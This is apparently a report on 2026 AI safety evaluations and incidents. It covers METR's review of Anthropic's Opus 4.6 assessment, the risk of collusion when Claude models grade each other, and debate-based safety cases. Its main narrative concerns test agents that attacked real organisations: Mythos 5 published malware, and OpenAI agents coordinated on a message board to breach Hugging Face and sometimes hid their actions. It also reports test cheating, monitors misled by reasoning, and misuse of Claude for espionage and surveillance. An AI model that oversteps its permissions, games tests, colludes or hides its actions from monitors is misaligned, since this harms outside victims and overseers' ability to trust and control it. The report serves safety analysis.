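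- An automated auditor, itself an AI system, found the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 models that had instructions to act strangely. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which could pass for ordinary incompetence.
- The automated audit rated four models with realistic training flaws as worse than the normal versions.
- A person working with an automated auditor picked out three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones.

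These results don't depend on the good conduct of Opus 4.6, and the tests could have failed. But most of the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic worked hard to conceal the flaw in only one of the exercises. METR commented after the first two that the flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so catching them was weak evidence that rarer or more sophisticated flaws would be caught. The success rate of 7 in 10 doesn't justify simply setting t to 30 per cent in the formula, since a capable model with something to hide might escape detection much more often than these did.

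METR was uncertain about Claim 3 mainly because Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by using realistic scenarios and by suppressing patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the thought of being tested. METR still expected models to recognise artificial scenarios, and wanted to know how often they did and how it changed their behaviour.

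The reviewers also knew of misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had not caught, although none of it was severe. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in quite the same way. METR reasoned that if the assessment missed these cases, it might have missed others.

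METR was particularly doubtful about three routes to catastrophe: persistently poor work on safety research, poisoned training data, and biased advice to governments. Anthropic's strongest reassurance about all three was that Opus 4.6 was not inclined to pursue them, so a mistaken alignment assessment would matter most there. METR still mostly agreed that each contributed little risk.

Overall, METR agreed with Anthropic's verdict. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That evidence avoids the circularity, because the model could not have altered the public's experience of using it. However, Anthropic could not have had this evidence when deciding whether to release the model.

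METR was not completely independent either. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, and METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how the company had scaled up training. METR said the removed information did not matter to its main conclusions. It also said it wanted future agreements to let a developer redact confidential details but not block a review.

### Claude models that grade other Claude models

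Opus 4.6 also faced tests that Opus 4.5 and earlier Claude models ran or scored. Anthropic used these models because people could not read all the transcripts. This avoids the simplest form of circularity, in which a model grades its own work, but the evaluators are also safeguarded agents from the same company.

A model that evaluates a related model could fail in two ways. If it is misaligned, it might deliberately hide the other model's faults, which Anthropic calls collusion. Even if it is honest, it might overlook a fault because it has the same one. Models from one family are likely to share some blind spots, and Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 partly on transcripts from earlier Claude models, so the model could have learned their mistakes.

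One of Anthropic's three kinds of evidence against collusion came from people reading transcripts. In the most important settings, researchers spent tens of hours doing this and found few important failures that the evaluators had missed, and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random or by other methods that did not use the evaluators' scores, so they could find cases that every Claude model had passed. This makes their findings good evidence against both missed failures and tampering. However, people read only a handful of the SHADE-Arena transcripts that a model had graded.

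Anthropic also set up scenarios in which a Claude model acting as a monitor could overlook another copy's bad behaviour. Anthropic saw nothing worrying, but Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. If Claude models cover for one another, a Claude grader might cover for the monitor too, so this check needs the same human reading as the others.

The third kind of evidence was a test of whether models favour their own answers. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed almost no such preference, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest one on questions of judgement. But the models knew which answers were their own, so a model that wanted to seem fair would have known when to be careful. The test also doesn't measure shared blind spots, because a grader that doesn't favour its own answers can still miss an error it would have made itself.

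METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews, such as the scan of training environments, and having people check the results. This would reduce the risk of collusion and of one system missing something important. Models from different companies may still share some weaknesses because they learn from much of the same public text.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons, a problem that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. Anthropic learned of this before the public release and disclosed it. A model that objected to the research and quietly did it badly would be much harder to catch than one that openly refused, and an evaluator with the same objection might not report it.

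### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic asked a Claude model, Mythos 5, to review part of the draft of its August 2026 risk report, which revealed the gap in the company's biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes to assess whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted what the company knew.

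The review opened with a declaration of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the draft candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms:

- One section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models were aligned, although it could have published a more general description.

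The second criticism affects whether other tests can be trusted, because a model trained on a test may have learned to pass it without becoming safer. Anthropic had said in February that it knew of no such leaks in the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic published the review and called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it did not delay the report.

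The criticisms are more useful than the praise. We would expect a reviewer biased in favour of Claude or Anthropic to leave problems out, but this one reported three, and staff could check each against the company's records. "Largely faithful" is harder to check, because an honest reviewer that found little wrong would have written it, and so would one that had missed a problem or was hiding one. A scheming model might include a few criticisms to make its praise more convincing, though there is no sign that this one did.

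Declaring a conflict of interest shows readers which parts of the review need other support, but it does not remove the conflict. Anthropic could get some of that support by planting false statements and omissions in a draft and counting how many the model reports. It could also let an outside reviewer see the redacted incident.

The model's review also revealed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about raising the rating for misaligned models from very low to low. Readers could not have learned this from the rating alone. The company said that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

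### Two arguments that need an honest model

Researchers foresaw some of these problems before models were doing so much of the work. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might use into four groups: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The last argument, called deference, was meant for when AI systems are much more capable than people, who might then be unable to assess the evidence themselves.

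A developer who relies on an adviser's judgement needs a reason to think the adviser is competent and honest. If the reason is that another adviser has approved it, the developer needs a reason to trust that one too. If the advisers approve each other, the argument is circular, no matter how many there are.

A good record on questions that people can check would help, as it does with human experts. But it is better evidence of competence than of honesty, because a dishonest adviser could answer the checkable questions truthfully and lie about the one that matters. A developer would therefore need other evidence about the adviser's aims, such as an examination of its internal workings or an argument that it could gain nothing by lying. Clymer and colleagues treated deference as one possible part of a safety case, and a developer could support deference with the other three kinds of argument.

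In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues relied on training to make an AI agent honest. The agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent through debates in which AI systems argue about an answer and point out flaws in each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that lies would be easier to expose than to defend, so the agent would learn that honest answers win debates.

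Their safety case has four steps:

1. The agent has become good at debating.
2. An agent that is good at these debates is mostly honest.
3. It stays honest while in use, because training continues.
4. Its work can tolerate the occasional error that remains.

The first step can fail if the agent deliberately underperforms in training. Trial-and-error training reinforces only answers that the model tries, so a model that never tries certain honest answers will not learn to give them. Its scores may level off, and the developer may conclude that it has learned all it can. The proposal therefore assumes that the agent explores its options properly.

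This assumption is close to what the safety case is meant to prove, since an agent that would never sabotage its own training is already well behaved in one important respect. The argument would be circular if a developer justified the assumption by saying that debate had made the agent honest. Buhl and colleagues instead stated the assumption as a condition and listed ways of meeting it among the open research problems.

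Stating the condition changes the conclusion from "this agent is honest" to "this agent is honest if it did not hold back in training and the other steps are sound". A sceptic who rejects the first statement can accept the second, because it does not require trusting the agent in advance. Researchers can also study whether an agent held back, which is a narrower question than whether it is good. For instance, they can train some agents to hold back and test whether their methods detect those agents. The danger is that someone later quotes the conclusion without the condition, which turns it back into premise 2, that safeguarded agents do not attack.

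Anthropic also listed events that would cast doubt on its case for Opus 4.6 unless it investigated further. They included a new model scoring above 60 per cent on SHADE-Arena, a study showing that a model of similar ability could get past all of Anthropic's audit methods, and models taking over a critical area of safety research without people regularly reviewing the work in depth. METR wanted to add the large-scale use of Claude by another major AI developer, whose safeguards might be weaker.

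Another event on Anthropic's list was a model passing an alignment audit and then attempting an unexpected, seriously misaligned action that could substantially raise one of the risks in the report. Such an attempt would be close to the strongest possible evidence that the audit was unsound, and people could recognise it without trusting a Claude model.

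## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

In January 2026, the month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of the model broke into an outside organisation's computer during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic learned of the break-in only in August, after it had published its safety assessment of Opus 4.6. By then it had discovered that three other Claude models had also attacked real organisations during tests. Nobody had asked the models to attack real targets, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any aim beyond the exercise.

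### What Anthropic told the models

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which developers use to measure how well a model can hack. The model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises used in these incidents. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but did not say where it could and could not look for the flag. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026).

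The table draws on the fuller account that Anthropic published in September.

| Model | What it appeared to believe | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The computers it attacked were part of the exercise | Took control of an outsider's system and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real but had agreed to take part | Copied user data and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
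| Mythos 5 | The whole internet was a simulation | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, and nearby computers were other contestants' targets | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files | It recognised that the company was real |

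Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target, which made the task impossible. It tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work.

Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then wrongly decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

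Only the research model stopped because it identified its target as real. In July Anthropic took some comfort from this, since the research model was the newest of the three models the company then knew about. Researchers later replayed the run many times from that point, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. When the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target.

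### Why nobody was watching

Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers that normally block hacking, because they would have blocked the skill it wanted to measure. It acknowledged in July that doing so is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it overlooked tests in that effort too.

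Staff had a good reason to turn off blocking, but, as on the contractors' platforms, it didn't justify leaving the activity unmonitored. They probably did so because they thought hacking inside a test was harmless. They believed the environment was sealed and saw little need to watch it, so they did not learn that it was open.

The argument assumed that the test machines were sealed off from the internet. That assumption was false, but the argument was not circular, because anyone could have disproved the assumption by trying to reach an outside website from one of the machines. Anthropic says that careful checks of this kind before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

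Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. It found three within a day, in a review of 141,006 test runs. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some from runs with internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found those transcripts, which included the January attack. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

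Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test, because a search that missed three in ten incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

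### Was Claude misaligned?

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The models' written reasoning had described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise, and Anthropic largely accepted this. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

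Its researchers had by then tested Mythos 5's account. They showed fresh copies of the model the results it had seen during the attack, one at a time and out of context, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the attack itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in about 1 per cent of its actions. It usually took signs of a real internet as signs of a very good simulation, just as Brian Kelley's investigators took his passing a lie-detector test as a sign that he was a brilliant spy.

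The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from 11 per cent to about 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. When told outright in a message that the site was live on the public internet, the model never published the package there, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

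So far, "misaligned" has meant acting on aims that the developers did not intend and would reject. That definition doesn't quite fit here, because all four models were pursuing the aim Anthropic had given them. Anthropic objects to how much harm they would risk to achieve it, which it calls recklessness, and to how they interpreted the evidence, which it calls biased reasoning.

A false belief excuses some of this behaviour. Someone who shoots at what an instructor has called a dummy has made a mistake, but someone who sees it move and shoots anyway is reckless. Mythos 5 was closer to reckless, because growing evidence that the target was real changed its statements much more than its actions. Opus 4.7 was mainly wrong about whether it had permission. When researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which it touched the real company's system fell from about 69 to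 23 per cent, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. The early Opus 4.6 never asked whether it had permission, but it had tried to quit. It is therefore fair to call Mythos 5 misaligned, though the word is rather harsh for the early Opus 4.6.

The false statement about internet access does not explain every case either. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran a test with internet access deliberately turned on and instructions that named several systems as off limits. According to OpenAI, the institute still identified 19 events in which models went too far. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models.

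The security company whose database Mythos 5 entered was equally exposed whether the model was malicious, careless or deceived. A threat model that lists only hostile insiders and outsiders who misuse a model would not have covered any of the four incidents.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor, a Claude model that Anthropic uses to review internal activity afterwards. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the transcript, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning would not always help, because the monitor caught the research model only through what that model had written about the harm it was doing.

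Anthropic did not trace the attacks to any one cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one when unsure. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them, which staff found more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

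### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents, which did not have open internet access, got out of their test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws, and they helped one another. Their main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for answers there to a hacking test called ExploitGym.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on an internal file server, and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled a later alarm did not know about this message board or understand its significance. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced it to agents in a test and decided the test did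 not need to stop. They may have reasoned that hacking was expected because the agents were in a hacking test.

In early July the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed the agents breaking into its own systems on 19 July and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services.

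OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning during much of its training and most of its internal coding, but not during these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Impossible tasks contributed here, as they did at Anthropic. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

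Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO". It took this as authorisation, although the fellow agent had no more authority than it did.

Some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), whereas Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases. But Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the Hugging Face attack only in the sense that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that the model had malicious goals of its own.

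In another episode, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and some employees had known for weeks. OpenAI then promised rules for disclosing such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

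### The September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the live internet during training. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and accessed a public chatbot. OpenAI explained, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet*, 2026).

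The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any agent that did get through, and in September it did. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. In July, when the other assumption had also failed, no such monitor was running on the tests, and the agents had been active for more than a week.

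OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training and testing of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. It decided not to restart the affected run, even though the training already penalised escapes of this kind.

Hours before announcing a pause in training its latest models, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had exceeded their instructions. In one case they found access keys for Department of Education data, and in another they reposted material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the agents do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information.

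### What the companies changed

Both companies now monitor their tests as they happen. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI requires that the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, staff could no longer let a test continue just because they had traced the alert to it.

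Anthropic also wrote rules for outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The firms must check that the environment is sealed before every test and that the task can be solved. They must also tell the model what is off limits, using an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a description ("You do not have internet access"). If the seal fails, the instruction still applies, but the description becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that everything it can reach is fake.

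Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the four incidents. This test is necessary but easy, because Anthropic built the monitors after studying that behaviour.

### Questions from governments

US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic in August and, dissatisfied with the reply, wrote again on 2 September. He asked whether anyone had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July, and how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment. He also doubted that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents, a doubt supported by the fact that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar had also asked Anthropic to confirm whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's September report disclosed a fourth and gave the results of the replay experiments he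 had requested.

METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to staff and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, for which their staff spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

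## Attacks carried out with safeguarded AI models

The models that attacked real systems during tests had no malicious user. In other attacks, a person intends the harm and gets a model to do much of the work. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but attackers can still use models that have had this training.

### What the claim assumes

The claim needs three premises:

1. The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests.
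2. The training works, so the model refuses whenever it recognises a request as harmful.
3. The model can recognise every harmful request.

A developer's records can confirm the first premise, and tests can measure how close the second is to being true. The third premise is the weak one, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts about the user and the target that the model has no access to. For example, a consultant hired to test a bank's security and a thief who wants to rob the bank may both ask which of its computers run outdated software, but only the consultant has the bank's permission.

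Better training does not solve this. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and 10 of them are thieves. A model that sees only the request can either refuse them all, which turns away 990 honest users, or answer them all, which helps 10 thieves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about highly technical biology research that could serve either medicine or weapons. A user's intent cannot be identified reliably in such research, so a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

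A developer who cites refusal tests as proof that safeguarded agents cannot be the attackers is claiming too much, but the argument is not circular. It would be circular if the developer treated the model's answering a request as proof that the request was harmless, since no misuse could then count against the claim. Anthropic does not argue this way. It calls its safeguards generally effective and publishes cases in which people got around them.

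### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group. It targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

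Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It searched for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. The estimate rests partly on the speed of the requests, which at times reached several per second, much faster than a person could type.

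A month earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a smaller case, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000. People were much more closely involved than in the espionage campaign.

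The espionage campaign is a counterexample to the claim. Claude was "extensively trained to avoid harmful behaviors", as Anthropic says, but an attacker still used it. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and Claude did not have the context that would have shown what the tasks were for.

Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. This unreliability was a flaw in its abilities rather than a safeguard, and it may not last. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals.

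### Three cases from 2026

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In three of them, Claude did work that could have been acceptable for a different customer.

The first was a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, and users paid to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for things Claude could not do, such as live video calls.

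Claude's instructions never to admit that it was automated were a clue. But users of an openly artificial companion might also want it to stay in character, and Claude could not see how the studio advertised its apps or charged for them. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which people disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but continued instead of refusing, so the second premise failed in those conversations.

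In the second case, one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

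Police in many countries intercept calls with a court's permission, so a request to build part of an interception system is not always harmful. But the consultant also had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the platform that writes dossiers. That change was in the software Claude was working on, so the evidence of harm available to Claude was stronger than it was for the dating apps.

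The third case involved two linked units that Anthropic associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. This unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that was disguised as a guide to prayer times and collected the identities of social media users.

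Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. A test that used only the explicit requests would have greatly overstated how safe Claude was for the people the units were watching.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The attackers used an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Scripps News' *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026) reported the next day that a US firm that tracks cryptocurrency suspected a North Korean unit. The FBI later blamed North Korea, which denied it.

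*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's account. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that contained malicious software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several interviews with a fake company. A coding test he downloaded for the interviews gave them control of his computer.

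On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the software that holds its customers' money. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to send instructions to the service that approves transfers. According to the dates in Constantin's article, the AI tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others. That is a smaller role than in the article's opening sentence, where Constantin writes that they used the tool to take control of the wallets themselves.

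Ori Segal, who runs a security company, made the same point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He lists the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and an overly broad permission, and says that "none of it required a model". In his view, the new element was that the victim had AI.

Neither Constantin nor Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, says which model the tool used or whether it had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The theft is therefore weak evidence about refusal training, but better evidence about access. An internal tool has to accept requests from staff, and an attacker who controls an employee's computer can send requests that appear to come from that employee. Even a model that refused every request it identified as harmful could therefore carry out the attacker's requests.

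Greig reports that Binance had stopped 57 attempted attacks on its staff by North Korean hackers that year. But it had no ready procedure for cancelling the access the thieves were using, and it lost time devising one while they moved the money out. Other platforms helped it freeze about $2.85 billion.

### Using several models together

Testers usually examine one model at a time, but attackers can use several. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that people can combine models to do harm even if each model is safe when tested by itself.

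Anthropic's 2026 cases show that people now routinely combine Claude with other models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. The consultant used Claude to help build the surveillance platform in Mali, but the platform runs on models installed on local computers. Anthropic stopped his design work by banning his account, but it could not switch off the finished system.

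Anthropic also found a platform for life scientists that sent biology requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Some of the platform's users were working on making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and such work can help with vaccines. But whether they got help depended on the other company's model as well as on Claude's refusals.

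Harmless answers from a safeguarded model could also help to produce a dangerous one through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. In its own research, Anthropic found that a model trained this way can help people with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject.

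Showing that a model refuses to carry out an attack does not show that it would be useless to the attacker. To show that, the developer would have to compare what an attacker could do with only the other available models to what the same attacker could do with the developer's model as well.

### What the safeguards achieve

Refusal training is still useful. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. All of this work took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on its stronger models block it. Anthropic judges that the researcher got limited, mostly clerical help, and much less than a stronger model would have given. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to help a Russian propaganda operation name real people as militants. Being named could have led security forces to act against them.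 The operator switched to anonymous sources and continued the propaganda without the names.

Attackers who use a company's model also leave records of their work on the company's computers, which a spy doing the same work by hand would not. The length and intensity of the 2025 espionage campaign eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. In several of the propaganda cases, Anthropic found the operation while it was still being prepared and stopped it before it had built an audience.

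Some attackers used stolen API keys, so in these records their activity appeared to belong to the keys' owners. One campaign against European political parties ran for a month this way. Banned attackers may also return, as the operator of the biology platform did within days. Anthropic's report covers only the most notable cases of misuse that Anthropic found, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of attacks the safeguards stop.

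Targets also have their own defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in November 2026 that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, CyberScoop reported. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Anthropic says none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software.

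This is reassuring for organisations that follow good practice, but it is not evidence that models refuse to help attackers. If anything, it suggests that the more dependable protection is the target's own defences, which work the same way whether the attacker uses Claude, a model with no safeguards or no model at all.

### What refusal training can support

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer. If each such request had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. They would also leave about nine refusals on record, giving the AI developer a good chance to notice. One answer is seldom enough for an attack, so the refusals and records together could stop many people who ask openly. These measures would be less effective against someone whose requests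 look ordinary, and Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the malware developer's requests were less direct.

A safety case can therefore use the premise that a model refuses a measured share of a stated kind of request when the harm is apparent from what the model can see. This supports the conclusion that attackers will need more time, money or skill, or will have to use a weaker model, but it doesn't justify leaving the safeguarded model off the list of tools an attacker might use. A company that gives such a model access to its internal systems still has to decide what the model may do when the person instructing it is an impostor.

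Developers can also look for information that a model lacks by checking who holds an account and comparing the account's requests over time. Anthropic has concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The safety of these programmes depends on how well the users are vetted.

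## Policies that rely on trusted developers and vetted users

Vetting users is one way to manage a dangerous model by controlling who has it. Three broader claims recur in AI policy:

- A dangerous model is safe if its developer keeps it for internal use.
- Giving the strongest hacking models to vetted defenders first helps defence more than attack.
- Responsible companies or governments should reach advanced AI before anyone else.

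Each claim can be read to mean that staff, vetted defenders or careful developers are less likely to do harm than whoever would otherwise have the model. This can be true even if some members of the trusted group are attackers. The claim becomes circular when someone treats membership as proof that a person will not attack.

### Keeping dangerous models inside the company

In November 2026, more than two dozen people told Axios about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Some people's solution was "for frontier intelligence to remain within top AI companies", which could still release products for business,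 science and mathematics.

There is a good case for limiting a model to trusted developers and vetted users. Criminals can't jailbreak a model they can't reach, and rivals can't distil it. The company can also watch a few thousand users more closely than many millions. The public can still get some of the benefits. For example, if a vetted mathematician uses the model to prove a theorem, other mathematicians can check the proof without using the model.

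But this case overlooks the possibility that the model itself is the attacker. As Mills points out, unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. No customer took part, so a ban on releasing the models would not have prevented it. Keeping a model internal could increase this danger if the company used it for more of its own research, where it could access code and help train its successors.

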